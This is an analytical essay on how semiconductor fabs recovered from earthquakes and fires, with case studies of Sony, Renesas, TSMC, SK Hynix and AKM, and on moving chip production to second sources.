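Here a is the acceleration, in gal, that the shaking reaches or exceeds for a total of 0.3 seconds. An intensity of 5-upper covers values of I from 5.0 to 5.5, or roughly 110 to 190 gal. The next step, 6-lower, covers 5.5 to 6.0, or roughly 190 to 340 gal. If Kikuyo's intensity was one step higher in 2016, the acceleration would typically have been 1.8 times as high, but the ratio could be anywhere from barely above one to about three.

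Even a factor of 1.8 might matter a great deal, because damage has thresholds. An unbolted machine slides only once the floor's acceleration overcomes friction, and a ceiling panel falls only when its clip fails. Somewhat stronger shaking can therefore leave a factory needing partial rebuilding instead of just an inspection.

Two large earthquakes also hit the plant, on 14 and 16 April 2016. The first may have cracked walls and shifted machines before the second struck, and inspectors who had begun work after the first had to start again.

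### Did preparation speed up the recovery?

Asked why the plant would recover so much faster than in 2016, a Sony representative first said that "the level of damage is so different this time", then credited ten years of strengthening the buildings and production equipment, experience in restarting quickly, planning with partner companies, and help from staff and partners after the earthquake.

These explanations overlap. A stronger building is damaged less in the same earthquake, so light damage may be a result of preparation. The three factors to separate are weaker shaking, less damage for a given amount of shaking, and faster work for a given amount of damage.

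The slow restart of the lower floors in 2016 is the best evidence that Sony later got faster at restoring production. The wafer cleanrooms had little damage that year but still stood idle for five weeks, while in 2026 the plant was restarting after one week. Damage to the wafer floors can't explain much of that difference, so the rest must come from the state of the floors above, aftershocks, or how well the staff knew what to do. Jiji Press attributes the faster recovery to the staff's preparation. After 2016 the factory made rules for checking the production site and drilled staff on them repeatedly. This explanation is plausible because a lightly damaged fab spends most of its downtime on checks, and people get better at checks with practice.

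Sony's other plants suggest that weaker shaking could explain Kikuyo's faster second recovery. One of them, which Sony had taken over on 1 April 2016, began restarting on 17 April, one day after the larger earthquake, and the Kagoshima plant never stopped, according to the company statement in *sony reports on kumamoto fab status* (2016). Sony had owned the first of these plants for barely two weeks, so its own preparations can hardly explain the quick restart, and the shaking there was presumably weaker. The gap between that plant's recovery and Kikuyo's in 2016 was about as large as the gap between Kikuyo's two recoveries, so differences in shaking could account for the whole improvement, though they may not have.

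I think weaker shaking is the most likely of the three explanations, but nobody has published the records from inside the plant that could show whether that is right.

### What fabs do to prepare

The usual measures work on different parts of the recovery, so an earthquake can test some of them and leave others untouched.

Dampers limit a building's sway by turning the frame's movement into heat, as shock absorbers do in a car. They help most on upper floors, which usually sway more than the ground and were the worst damaged at Sony's factory in 2016.

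After Taiwan's 1999 earthquake, a team from the industry body SEMI found that few foundries had bolted their equipment to the floor, according to Semiconductor Digest, so machines tended to slide or topple. A bolted tool that stays in place still needs checking, but nobody has to move it back and reconnect its pipes. However, bolting passes the floor's shaking straight into the machine, while the most precise tools stand on soft mounts that keep out everyday vibration. Those tools need stops that let them move freely in normal use but restrain them in an earthquake.

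The SEMI team also found that most of the cleanroom damage was in cleanrooms that did not meet the industry's guidelines. All of the cleanrooms went through the same earthquake, but whether this finding supports hardening depends on how many of them met the guidelines. If nine in ten did not, we would expect nine-tenths of the damage to be in those cleanrooms even if the guidelines were useless.

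Automatic shutdown systems detect an earthquake's fastest waves, which are weak, and close gas valves or stop the machines before the strong shaking arrives. Close to the epicentre, this gives a few seconds at most. Shutdown can prevent a fire or a gas leak, and sometimes keeps a robot arm from dropping a wafer, but engineers still need time to recheck everything that stopped.

Backup power can explain little of the speed of recovery in 2026, because Renesas and TSMC had little need for any generators they had installed since 2016. Renesas (2026) reported the morning after the earthquake that both of its Kumamoto plants had working power and air conditioning and were maintaining cleanroom conditions. TSMC's fab also had power and water.

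Spare parts and borrowed engineers shorten repairs. TrendForce's *Kumamoto Fab Restart Update* (2026) reports that TSMC sent resources to its Kumamoto subsidiary after assessing the situation. A company with a dozen similar fabs elsewhere can do this more easily than one with a single plant, provided the same disaster has not stopped the others.

### One earthquake, very different recoveries

If preparation decided how fast a fab recovers, well-prepared plants in the same earthquake should have recovered at similar speeds. They did not.

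| Plant, July 2026 | Reported condition | Restart | Old capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renesas, Nishiki | Fallen ceiling panels, cracked walls | 29 July | 31 July |
| TSMC, Kikuyo | Tools needing checks and calibration | By 4 August | By 4 August |
| Sony, Kikuyo | No major damage | 4 August | Mid-August (expected) |
| Renesas, Kawashiri | Cracked walls, water leaks, no pure water | 4 August | 23 August |

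Renesas owns two of these plants, Nishiki and Kawashiri. Nishiki took 3 days to return to its pre-earthquake capacity, and Kawashiri took 26. The reported damage sounds similar, except that Kawashiri temporarily lost its supply of pure water. The plants may also do different work. In *UPDATE 3* (2026), Renesas measures Kawashiri's capacity by wafer input, but not Nishiki's. If Nishiki does not process wafers from the beginning, it has far fewer delicate steps to restore.

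Sony and TSMC are a closer comparison, because their plants are in the same town and had the same 5-upper shaking. TSMC announced that its fab was fully back to normal on 4 August, the day Sony began restarting. TSMC's building is much newer, which may have helped. But the day before the announcement, TrendForce had reported that the fab was still halted for inspections and that TSMC had given no firm date for a restart. Either the inspections went well, or by "normal" TSMC means less than Sony's "pre-earthquake levels", which refers to output.

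Renesas's forecasts for Kawashiri were accurate. On 31 July it planned to restart the plant on 5 August and return to its previous wafer input about three weeks later. Renesas's *UPDATE 4* (2026) reports that the plant restarted a day early, and its *Update 5 (FINAL)* (2026) reports that it reached full wafer input 19 days later, on the evening of 23 August. By contrast, Renesas had to revise its forecast for Naka repeatedly in 2011. Engineers can predict a recovery well when they can walk into an intact cleanroom the next morning, which seems to be one of the benefits of light damage.

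The 2016 earthquakes also struck Kawashiri. Renesas restarted part of the plant on 22 April that year, six days after the larger earthquake, and returned to its pre-earthquake wafer input roughly a month after that. In 2026 the plant restarted after seven days and reached full wafer input after 26. Full recovery was therefore perhaps a week and a half faster than in 2016, but the restart was no faster.

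Renesas's gain at Kawashiri was much smaller than Sony's, but it may be a fairer test of what ten years' preparation achieved. The worst shaking in 2016 was in Mashiki, next to Sony's plant in Kikuyo. In 2026 it was in Uki and Hikawa, on the other side of Kumamoto and closer to Kawashiri. Sony's plant therefore faced weaker shaking in 2026 than in 2016, while Kawashiri may not have. If so, the benefit of preparation is closer to Renesas's gain than to Sony's. However, Kawashiri had less room to improve because it had recovered quickly in 2016.

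The gap between the two recoveries was larger at Naka. A magnitude 7.4 earthquake off Fukushima stopped the factory again on 16 March 2022, and Renesas restored its previous capacity in about a week. In 2011, it had taken 82 days just to restart production. Renesas had reason to strengthen the factory between the two earthquakes, but the 2011 earthquake, at magnitude 9.0, also released about 250 times as much energy, and its strong shaking lasted for minutes. The 2022 recovery mostly shows how short a stoppage can be when the building withstands the shaking.

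### The help that was still there

Most of these stoppages were more for inspection than repair. The headline of Yu (2026), *Kumamoto quake hits electronics cluster, but impact remains concentrated in inspection-related stoppages*, describes the 2026 earthquake the same way. The main exception is Sony's plant in 2016, where machines and cleanrooms were damaged and restoration took three and a half months. The cases therefore fall at the mild end of the scale from interruption to loss.

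The fabs also had a key supplier nearby to support a restart. Tokyo Electron, one of the world's largest makers of chip tools, has plants in Koshi and Ozu, the towns next to Kikuyo. The plants make machines that clean wafers and coat them with photoresist, according to 凤凰网. Tokyo Electron found no major damage there and planned to reopen on 3 August, TrendForce reported. TSMC said that its supply of materials was secure.

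In 2016, some of Sony's suppliers with factories in the same region delivered late, but Sony managed by adjusting inventories and soon had a date for supply to return to normal. It could also keep making sensors elsewhere, because Kumamoto was only one of its five sensor plants. Analysts told Reuters at the time that the supply of phone sensors would hardly suffer, since Sony made most of them at other sites.

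Most importantly, staff were able to get to work. Renesas reported no injuries in 2026, and its staff were inspecting the cleanrooms the next morning despite continuing aftershocks. Sony had a few minor injuries across its plants. Rules and drills help a lot in these conditions, but much less if the people who practised them cannot get to work.

### TSMC's earthquakes in Taiwan

TSMC has more experience recovering from earthquakes than any other chipmaker, and its recoveries are the closest precedents for the fabs that make AI chips. However, the evidence is mostly company statements about restoring tools, which takes less time than restoring wafer output.

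After the February 2016 earthquake near Tainan, TSMC first expected to fully restore more than 95% of its tools within two or three days. It later found that the shaking had damaged more of the wafers in process than it had estimated, and warned customers of delays. The recovery rate after the April 2024 earthquake, more than 70% of TSMC's tools within 10 hours, should therefore also be read with caution.

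TSMC's financial losses are easier to compare. After insurance, it put them at about NT$3 billion (roughly US$90 million) for the April 2024 earthquake and NT$5.3 billion (US$160 million) for the one on 21 January 2025. Each loss was less than 1% of its revenue for the quarter. The January earthquake cost more although it was far smaller, with a magnitude of 6.4 against 7.2. It struck close to TSMC's fabs in Tainan, while the April earthquake was off the east coast, across the mountains from the fabs. Because location affects losses, a cheap or quick recovery after a distant earthquake is weak evidence that TSMC had become better prepared, just as the higher loss in January is weak evidence that it had become less prepared.

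TSMC took eight days to reach 90% of its wafer production after the 1999 earthquake, which isn't directly comparable to the 10 hours of 2024 because the 2024 figure counts tools, not wafers. Some of the difference surely reflects 25 years of progress, since few foundries had bolted down their tools in 1999. But the 1999 earthquake also crippled the power grid. TSMC's cleanrooms, air handling, water and power distribution all withstood the shaking that year, Semiconductor Digest reports. On the third day the company was still getting only a quarter of its usual electricity, and it spent more of the eight days waiting for full power than restarting its fabs.

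## Fires that destroyed production equipment

After the earthquakes in Kumamoto and Taiwan, engineers could check, realign or repair most of the machines. A fire can destroy machines beyond repair, and soot and corrosive fumes may ruin much of the equipment that didn't burn. The owner then has to buy replacements from a small number of toolmakers. Bombs and missiles would probably do similar damage, so fires are the closest peacetime precedents for a wartime attack on a fab.

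Recovery from fab fires varies a lot. Renesas restored its Naka factory to full capacity about three months after a fire in 2021, while the Korean memory maker SK Hynix took nearly five months to do the same in Wuxi, China, after one in 2013. Asahi Kasei Microdevices (AKM) has apparently never reopened the fab in southern Japan that it lost to a fire in 2020.

### Naka in 2021

At 2:47 am on 19 March 2021, excess electric current set fire to a copper-plating machine in the building that houses the 300 mm line at Renesas's Naka factory. The fire burned for five and a half hours. Two days later, Renesas reported that it had burned 11 machines and about 600 of the 12,000 square metres of cleanroom on the first floor. The second floor was untouched but could not operate alone because wafers move between the two floors.

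By 30 March, engineers had examined more than 90% of the equipment on the first floor, and Renesas had raised its count of machines disabled by the fire to 23. That was about 4% of the line's machines, which numbered about 550 according to The Asia Business Daily's *Concerns Over Prolonged Car Semiconductor Supply Shortage Due to Renesas Fire*.

| 2021 | Days after the fire | What happened | Capacity |
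|---|---|---|---|
| 19 March | 0 | Fire | 0% |
| 9 April | 21 | Cleanroom running again | 0% |
| 17 April | 29 | Production restarts | Just under 10% |
| 27 May | 69 | Last replacement machine arrives | Not published |
| 31 May | 73 | | 88% |
| 24 June | 97 | Full capacity | 100% |
| Third week of July | About 120 | Shipments back to normal (forecast) | |

Losing 4% of the machines can cost far more than 4% of the output, because the scarcest kind of machine limits the whole line:

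capacity of the line = the smallest, over all steps, of (working machines × wafers per machine per day ÷ visits per wafer)

The fire damaged three of Naka's seven copper-plating machines, for example, according to Renesas' *UPDATE 6* (2021). If all seven had been running at full capacity before the fire, losing those three, out of 550 machines, would have limited the whole line to 57% of its previous output.

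Renesas was lucky that any of its plating machines survived. Kelly reported for Reuters, in *Japan calls for Renesas help from equipment makers at home and overseas*, that the company had to replace seven, which could take several months, but seven was apparently the number on the line, not the number lost. If all seven had burned, Renesas could not have finished any wafer that still needed copper until a new machine was working. The four surviving machines also had a different internal structure from the one that caught fire, so Renesas did not expect the same fault in them. If they had been identical, it might have had to leave them switched off.

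### Cleaning, then waiting for machines

The restart date depended on the cleaning. Crews reinforced beams, cleaned the floor, the walls and the spaces under the floor and above the ceiling, and replaced the air filters. As many as 1,600 people a day came from toolmakers, construction companies and other firms, according to Renesas' *UPDATE 5* (2021). Two days after the fire, Renesas had promised to restart the line within a month. It met that deadline, restarting the line eight days after the cleanroom.

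Reaching full capacity took another 68 days, which cleaning cannot explain. Some of that wait is normal, since a restarted line climbs gradually even when all its machines work. Renesas's Kawashiri plant took 19 days to go from restart to full wafer input after the July 2026 earthquake, which did not destroy machines on this scale. If Naka would have needed about as long with its machines intact, missing machines are the obvious explanation for the other seven weeks.

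On 30 March 2021, Renesas expected shipments to recover fully about 100 days after the fire if every necessary machine arrived by the end of April. The last one arrived on 27 May, about four weeks late. In June, Renesas's *UPDATE 10* (2021) forecast that shipments would recover in the third week of July, about three weeks later than originally forecast.

That last machine was a polisher, which flattens the wafer between layers. Renesas' *UPDATE 9* (2021) gave the line's capacity as 88% at the end of May, when the polisher had been delivered but was not yet ready for production. The 12% shortfall would roughly fit a line that needed eight polishers and had seven, though the real number is a guess. Renesas expected to have the polisher working by mid-June, and the line reached 100% four weeks after the delivery. A replacement machine may therefore need weeks after delivery before it can process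 wafers for sale.

Judging the recovery by the date of full capacity gives too much weight to the last few percent and understates what the 1,600 helpers could contribute. If capacity rose in a straight line between the published figures, Naka lost the equivalent of about 54 days of full production, 29 of them before the restart. The wait for machines made the recovery long, but more than half of the loss occurred in the first month, when cleaning and repair were the bottleneck and extra people could help.

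Customers also did better than the dates suggest, because about three-quarters of the work in process survived. Renesas planned to start shipping chips from first-floor wafers about 60 days after the fire, and from second-floor wafers after about 90 days.

### How Renesas found the machines

Spring 2021 was a bad time to need chipmaking equipment, because demand for electronics had surged in the pandemic, carmakers were cutting production for lack of chips, and chipmakers around the world were trying to expand. Renesas made 30% of the world's car microcontrollers, according to Kelly and Lee's *Japan urges support for fire-hit Renesas as global chip woes deepen*, and about two-thirds of the chips from the burned line went to the car industry.

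The Japanese government doesn't usually intervene for a single company, but this time officials at the trade ministry called and emailed toolmakers in Japan and abroad. An official told Reuters that the ministry could not compel anyone. He would not name the companies but said there were "more than a few". The Japan Times (2021) reported that the industry minister, Hiroshi Kajiyama, said the government was talking to equipment makers, including some in Taiwan, about faster deliveries.

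The machines came sooner than Renesas had first expected. On 30 March, it expected only 11 of the 23 to arrive in April and warned that some might not arrive until after June. By 19 April, it had confirmed April delivery for 17. One more was due in May, and Renesas was still negotiating a date for another.

Renesas needed to buy only 19 machines instead of 23 for the time being, because some of the new ones had a higher capacity than those they replaced. The higher capacity also suggests that at least some of the replacements were newer models, not second-hand copies of the old ones. Used machines, an obvious option after a fire at an older fab, don't seem to have been the main solution here, or at least Renesas did not present them as such.

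It is unclear how much the government's calls achieved. A Renesas spokeswoman said only that the help "might help push things along". The toolmakers had their own reason to hurry, since Renesas is a regular customer. The maker of the machine that caught fire, which was already leading an investigation into the cause, also had its reputation to protect. The warning about June, like the first forecasts after the 2011 earthquake, may have been a cautious guess by people who had not yet heard back from their suppliers.

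When toolmakers have full order books, delivering a machine to Renesas early probably means delivering one to another customer late. This can still benefit the world's chip supply. One polisher perhaps accounted for 12% of the output of a working line at Naka, while in a half-built fab it would have stood idle until hundreds of other machines arrived. The argument works for 19 machines, but it gets weaker as more machines need replacing, because a fab that has lost most of its equipment is in the same position as a half-built one.

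### Wuxi in 2013

SK Hynix is a useful contrast to Renesas because its early announcements were very wrong. Its Wuxi plant made half of the company's computer memory chips and nearly 15% of the world's DRAM, the working memory in computers and phones, according to Fox Business' *SK Hynix says operations partly resumed at fire-hit China plant*.

The fire at the SK Hynix plant broke out on 4 September 2013 during equipment installation and was out after 90 minutes. By the next day, SK Hynix had announced that the production equipment was undamaged and that it expected no material effect on supply (De Maesschalck, 2013, *SK Hynix plant to resume operations soon*). Three days after the fire, it said the plant was partly running again.

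The Wuxi site had two fabs. Handy reports in *SK hynix Revises Outlook on Fire Damage* that the undamaged fab had reopened and SK Hynix was still assessing the other. Chai (2013), an analyst at Digitimes Research, wrote instead that the damaged line had partly resumed production.

Handy's version fits the later figures better. *SK Hynix's Wuxi Fab to Recover Fully from Fire Damage by Mid-January* (Kuo, 2013) reports that the fire stopped production for a month and cut the world's DRAM supply by 10% in one month. That loss is about two-thirds of the whole plant's output, which would be hard to explain if both fabs had been working again within days.

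The date of full recovery is equally uncertain. SK Hynix said the plant had been in full operation since November, but its customers were still short of chips, according to Evertiq's *SK Hynix still fighting the affects of the fire* (2013). Cycle time would usually explain this discrepancy, since wafers started in November would not become chips until the new year.

In December 2013, the market researcher TrendForce did not expect SK Hynix's Wuxi fab to return to its old capacity of 130,000 wafers a month until mid-January, according to Silicon Semiconductor's *SK Hynix's Wuxi fab to recover by mid January 2014*. Installation normally takes four to six weeks, and crews were trying to finish it in three. On 28 January, *SK Hynix Q4 net profit hit by plant fire* (2014) reported that production should be back to normal at the end of the month, nearly five months after the fire.

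TrendForce, an outside firm, made a better forecast the day after the fire. It predicted that rebuilding the cleanroom would take at least half a year, judging by fires at the Taiwanese chipmakers Winbond in 1996 and UMC in 1998, according to Evertiq's *Fire accident in SK Hynix may lead to potential shortage*. It later widened the range to between three and six months, which turned out to be right. TrendForce had no information about the damage that SK Hynix lacked, and based its forecast on how long recovery had taken after the earlier fires. SK Hynix would have been reluctant to publish such a long estimate while trying to calm investors.

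SK Hynix did not completely rebuild its contaminated cleanroom, and may have saved some time by accepting a worse one. TrendForce doubted whether the share of working chips would return to its old level. If it did not, the plant would have made fewer working chips than before, even at "full capacity" in wafers. The same shortcut would be riskier for a maker of car chips, which have to meet stricter standards.

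DRAM prices rose by nearly 20% after the fire, although analysts had expected them to fall in the second half of 2013. DRAM from different makers is largely interchangeable, so buyers everywhere paid more. The higher prices reduced the financial harm to SK Hynix, whose operating profit fell by a third from the previous quarter but was still 785 billion won (about $725 million).

### Smoke without much fire

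How long a fire burns is a poor guide to how long recovery takes. The Wuxi fire was shorter than the Naka fire, but Wuxi did not recover sooner. The Philips fire of 17 March 2000 in Albuquerque, New Mexico, is an even clearer example. Lightning disturbed the fab's power supply and started a small fire. It was out in about ten minutes, but smoke and water had already contaminated the cleanrooms and ruined wafers. Philips at first told customers to expect a delay of about a week, but the disruption lasted for months. Ericsson, the Swedish phone maker, had no other source for some of the chips and put its lost sales at about $400 million.

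The Albuquerque fire destroyed little of Philips's equipment, so it is better evidence about contamination than about replacing machines. It suggests that a strike could stop a fab without hitting the production floor if smoke got into the air system.

### The fab that did not come back

The fire at AKM's fab in Nobeoka, on the southern island of Kyushu, started on 20 October 2020 and took three days to put out, according to Evertiq's *Semiconductor fab ravished by fire for more than three days* (2020). Part of the building collapsed on the second day. The fab made chips for audio equipment, including converters that turn digital files into sound and back.

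According to the audio trade site Strata-gee, AKM at first expected to repair the fab and reopen it in about six months. Six months later, it had not begun to clear the debris. Evertiq's *Clean-up started at fire damaged AKM's Nobeoka plant* (2021) reported that the police and the fire department, who were still looking for the cause, had agreed to let the company start cleaning up the fifth floor in mid-April. The Naka line, six months after its own fire, had been back at full capacity for almost three months.

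The clean-up was dangerous as well as late. The fifth-floor ceiling had collapsed, and AKM had to plan any work around the risk to the rest of the building. ChemSec's *Controversies* (2024), an environmental group's note on the parent company's record, says the fire also left dioxin, and fluoride in the water used to fight it. A thousand people working in parallel helped greatly at Naka in 2011, where the building was sound. They would have helped much less at AKM, because most of them would have had to stay out of a building that might collapse.

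More than a year after the fire, AKM was still removing debris. In Evertiq's *AKM is still puzzled by the fire from 2020*, a spokesman said the damage was too severe to identify the cause, the company had not decided whether to rebuild, and it had moved the staff to other jobs. Some of Strata-gee's contacts had heard that AKM planned to renovate the fab, while others had heard that the company would abandon it.

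The plant seems not to have restarted. ChemSec still called its future uncertain in October 2024, though the company notices it cited were from 2020 and early 2021. Miyazaki Prefecture's *Map of The Major Semiconductor Factory in Miyazaki*, a guide to the local chip industry with staff numbers as recent as January 2025, is better evidence. It lists only one major chip factory in Nobeoka, Asahi Kasei's first production department, which makes magnetic sensors. The fab that burned, Production Center No. 2, is not on the list. This is indirect evidence, and the owner may still have plans for the site, but for customers, four years without a restart is a failed recovery.

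Other chipmakers, including Renesas, agreed to make some of AKM's products, but AKM did not expect to ship some of its converters until the third quarter of 2022, nearly two years after the fire.

The thin public record of how this case ended is an example of the selection bias that also affects accounts of Naka's repair in 2011. Renesas issued numbered updates on its 2021 fire through the evening the line reached 100%, while AKM answered a trade journalist's detailed questions with a short statement.

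### Why some owners rebuild and others don't

The most obvious difference is the extent of the damage. The building at Naka needed some reinforcement but stood, and 96% of the machines were usable, whereas the structure at Nobeoka had failed.

Structural damage probably explains the difference better than demand does, although weak demand may have made AKM's decision easier. The burned line at Naka brought in about ¥13 billion (roughly $120 million) a month during a worldwide chip shortage, and Wuxi made half of SK Hynix's computer memory chips, while chips for hi-fi equipment are a smaller business. But AKM reportedly meant to reopen within six months, at a time when it presumably knew its own market quite well. It learned only later how badly the building was damaged. Chips of nearly every kind also became scarcer in 2021, which should have made rebuilding more attractive.

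AKM's parent company, Asahi Kasei, chose to close another of its plants in Nobeoka after a tornado wrecked it in September 2019. The plant was about 19 years old and made fabric for disposable nappies. *Closure of Nobeoka Eltas Plant* attributes the decision to the high cost of repair, the worn state of the equipment and a restoration time of more than a year.

Although chips differ from fabric, the same reasoning applies to an old fab. Its machines have already paid for themselves, so it can make money on cheap chips as long as it doesn't have to replace them. If they burn, the owner has to justify the price of a new factory based on the old fab's income. This weakens the case for rebuilding mature fabs in particular, because a leading-edge fab earns far more per wafer and its owner would have a much stronger reason to rebuild, however difficult that was.

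A lack of money probably wasn't what stopped Asahi Kasei from building a replacement fab. ICIS's *Japan’s Asahi Kasei FY2020 net profit falls on weak materials business* (2021) reports that the company booked an extraordinary loss of ¥22.3 billion for the fire, about 13% of that year's operating income. A replacement could have cost several times as much, since the loss reflects the book value of old assets, but the group was large and could have borrowed.

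Insurance is harder to assess because companies publish little about it. Even if a payout would cover rebuilding, the owner may not find it worthwhile, and may well spend the money elsewhere if the policy allows it. A policy that pays the full replacement cost only if the owner rebuilds would encourage rebuilding. In a war, these incentives might not apply, since ordinary property policies commonly exclude war damage and the owner would have to seek government money instead.

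Delay also makes a rebuild less likely. While AKM waited to clear its fifth floor, other companies' fabs took over some of its products and its engineers settled into new jobs. Each month left less business for a new fab to win back and fewer people who remembered how to run the old one.

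## Moving production elsewhere and building in a hurry

After AKM lost its fab, it still sold some chips because other companies made them on its behalf. Moving production is the main alternative to repair, and it can start before anyone has inspected the damage. The replacement chips have to come from idle machines, machines taken off other work, or a new fab.

Hopes that such a move can be quick owe a lot to a factory that did not make chips at all.

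### The brake valves of 1997

On 1 February 1997, a fire at a plant owned by Aisin Seiki, one of Toyota's closest suppliers, destroyed nearly all the production lines for proportioning valves. These valves are about the size of a cigarette packet and control the pressure on a car's rear brakes to help prevent skidding. Aisin made all of them at that plant, 32,500 a day, and almost every Toyota needed one. Stocks would last two or three days, but replacing the special-purpose machines could take months.

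Toyota closed nearly all its assembly plants on 4 and 5 February and began reopening them on the 6th. By 17 February they were building 15,500 vehicles a day, as planned before the fire. Aisin was still making less than a tenth of the valves, and more than sixty other firms made the rest.

Nishiguchi and Beaudet reconstructed the effort in *Self-Organization and Clustered Control in the Toyota Group* (1997) from interviews with managers at six of the companies. Aisin opened an emergency office while the lines were still burning, and the next day it began faxing drawings to firms that had offered help. Those firms machined the valves from forged blocks, and Aisin assembled and inspected them. The firms didn't have Aisin's special machines, so they used machining centres, which can be programmed to cut and drill different shapes.

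Koritsu Sangyo, a supplier with 320 employees, finished the first prototype on 3 February and started volume production the next day. Denso freed about 40 machining centres by sending some of its other work elsewhere and was making 1,600 valves a day by 5 February. One workshop had six employees and made its own drills.

The method was slow and expensive. Toyota at first needed more than two minutes to make each valve, and Denso alone spent over ¥300 million, which Aisin repaid. But the work was spread so widely that each firm had to make only about 500 valves a day on average. Aisin had taken back 60% of production by mid-March and nearly all of it by the end of the month.

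Before the shutdown, the Toyota group's plants were running at full capacity with heavy overtime, because buyers were hurrying to beat a tax rise in April. The shutdown probably created spare capacity, since suppliers that could not deliver parts to Toyota had machines and workers with less to do. These suppliers were also losing money every day until the valves arrived.

### Why chips are harder to move

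A note in *The Toyota Group and the Aisin Fire*, the published version of the same study, describes the valves as fairly mature products and Aisin's technology as neither especially advanced nor proprietary. A good machinist with a drawing, a metal block and a gauge could make one and check it the same day.

A chip's design is closely tied to the factory that makes it. The pattern for each layer is on a mask, a plate that the lithography machine shines light through. Designers draw these patterns for one manufacturing process, which has its own transistor behaviour and its own limits on how close two lines can be. If production moves to a fab that uses a different process, they have to adapt the design and order new masks. Engineers then tune the recipes and run test wafers, which take a full cycle time to finish.

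The time needed to move a chip is therefore roughly:

time to move = redesign and masks + cycle time for test wafers + qualification + cycle time for wafers to sell

Suppose that redesign and masks take two months, qualification takes three months, and the cycle time is three months. The first saleable wafers would then come out after eleven months, even if every test succeeds. This is close to the "nearly a year" that the Toyota expert at Naka thought a move would take. If the second fab already has approved masks and recipes, the wait is only the three-month cycle time.

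Car chips are even harder to move, partly because of the line certification and chip-specific software that tied carmakers to Naka. Matsuo points out that a fab making ordinary chips also needs substantial investment and process changes to reach the quality carmakers require. After those changes, its other products may cost more to make and be better than their buyers need. A foundry would reasonably want a promise of steady orders before agreeing to make the changes, but a customer in an emergency wants a few months' supply.

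Even a planned move between two fabs of the same company takes time. In June 2024 the American chipmaker Analog Devices told customers that it would add UMC's fab in Japan as an alternative to UMC's fab in Taiwan for two of its chips. According to Analog Devices' *Addition of UMC/Japan as an Alternate Wafer Fab Source* (2024), customers had 30 days to ask for samples or more data, and would receive no chips from Japan for about three months. The three months don't include any engineering work that Analog Devices did before the notice.

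### Second sources for Naka

Renesas began moving Naka's products within weeks of the 2011 earthquake. Evertiq's *Renesas restarts Naka operations ahead of schedule* (2011) reports that the company's own fabs at Saijo, Tsugaru and Tsuruoka took over some of them, and that transfers to outside foundries began in April. GlobalFoundries, an American foundry, was to make chips from Naka's 200 mm car-chip line, and TSMC those from the 300 mm line.

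Matsuo reports that by June, three months after the earthquake, these second sources provided about 10% of Naka's old capacity, and that Renesas expected 50% by October. Naka itself was restarting in June. If the October forecast referred to wafers started, the finished chips would have arrived a couple of months later. Repairing Naka was faster for most products, even though the fab was badly damaged.

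Renesas chose GlobalFoundries because it had taken over an old Hitachi fab that some Renesas engineers already knew could make the chips. The fab was probably in Singapore, since Design News reports that Renesas shifted some production to "dual fabs" there and in Taiwan. Naka had also belonged to Hitachi, so the two fabs were more likely to have similar processes, and the designs and recipes would need fewer changes. The engineers' knowledge of the fab also saved them from having to test a list of unfamiliar factories.

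Tsugaru was also a former Hitachi fab, but Saijo came from Mitsubishi Electric, so a shared history helped but was not essential. Renesas had been working on second production sites before the earthquake, so it may have prepared some products for Saijo in advance.

Renesas also had less experience with outsourcing than some of its rivals. In 2009 it bought 10–20% of its production from foundries, while Texas Instruments bought 55%. A company that already shares its designs with a foundry has done much of the work needed to transfer production before a disaster happens.

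After the earthquake, Renesas tried to do more of this work ahead of time. It planned to make some chips in several fabs, so that it could supply them within three months of a disaster. For custom chips, it offered to have masks made and approved at a second fab in advance. For chips on older processes, it would hold stock instead. In 2012 it signed a microcontroller agreement with TSMC. In a statement included in the announcement (TSMC, 2012), Renesas linked the deal to the earthquake and to a planned "fab network".

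The three-month target is about as long as a wafer takes to make, so even a well-prepared second source leaves a gap in supply that only stockpiled chips can fill. This may be why Renesas urged customers to hold enough chips to last 3.5 to 4.5 months.

### Substitutes after the 2021 fire at Naka

The March 2021 fire at Naka tested these preparations. About two-thirds of the burned line's products could technically be made elsewhere, but demand for chips was so high that Renesas could not move them all at once, according to its *Notice Regarding the Semiconductor Manufacturing Factory (Naka Factory) Fire (Summary of Updates)* (2021).

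Eleven days after the fire, Renesas estimated that foundries could replace just over 90% of two months' lost production for products suited to outsourcing, and that its own fabs could replace 73% for products suited to them. By 19 April, it had raised the foundry figure to 98% by finding more capacity and earlier start dates. If these percentages apply to the two-thirds of products that could move, and those products made up a similar share of output, foundries and Renesas's own fabs would together replace between half and two-thirds of the two months' production.

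That is far better than 10% after three months in 2011, probably largely because of the preparation. But the burned line made chips on larger wafers and with newer processes than the car-chip line of 2011, which may have made it easier to find foundries.

The plans do not show when the substitutes reached customers. SemiMedia's *Renesas to make auto chips at Saijo factory after Naka factory fire* (2021) reports that the Saijo fab was making some car chips by early April, though Renesas did not disclose the volume. In June, Renesas said only that alternative production was contributing as planned, according to Evertiq's *Renesas is back to 100% after the fire* (2021). Wafers started at a foundry in April would mostly have become finished chips in July or later, when Naka's own shipments were due to recover. Many of the substitutes may therefore have refilled empty stocks after the worst of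 the shortage, unless the foundries already had the same chips in production.

### AKM's customers change their products

AKM had a harder task after its 2020 fire, because its fab was gone and it was less prepared. It talked with customers about switching to other products and asked rival chipmakers to supply them. Where no alternative existed, it prepared to have its own chips made elsewhere, according to Evertiq's *AKM is looking to solve supply issues following the fire* (2021).

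Renesas was one of the companies that helped AKM. Evertiq's *Renesas steps up and lends capacity to AKM after the fire* reports that Renesas had made the first samples of AKM's chips at its Naka plant by early 2021 and could start volume production from the spring. Then Naka caught fire on 19 March. It is unclear whether AKM's chips were meant for the line that burned. But Naka was already running at more than 90% of capacity when the fire started, according to Strata-gee, so it had little room for other companies' chips.

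Those chips were for cars. AKM needed much longer for audio converters. In January 2022, fifteen months after the fire, it began sending out samples of 13 new models, with mass production due in the third quarter. Strata-gee's *AKM Fire Update* cites reports that AKM would phase out the old ones. If a chip has to be redesigned for a different fab anyway, replacing it with a better model costs relatively little extra, but customers then have to redesign their own products to use it.

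Some customers planned to redesign their products rather than rely on AKM's recovery. Millennia Media, which makes studio equipment, used AKM converters in a new microphone preamplifier and had about a year's stock. It planned to redesign the circuit in case AKM was not back by late 2021, according to a company post quoted in Pro Tools Expert's *AKM factory fire could affect supply of A to D* (2020). For a small firm with few products, a redesign may be quicker than waiting for a chipmaker to resume production.

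### Nokia and Ericsson after the Philips fire

Nokia and Ericsson together received 40% of the chips made at the Philips plant in Albuquerque, according to Walker and Wilson. Ericsson's *The problem with mobile phones*, a company history, reports that almost at once after the fire in March 2000, Nokia's managers went to Philips's head office in Amsterdam to demand extra resources and its engineers began redesigning products to depend less on the damaged plant.

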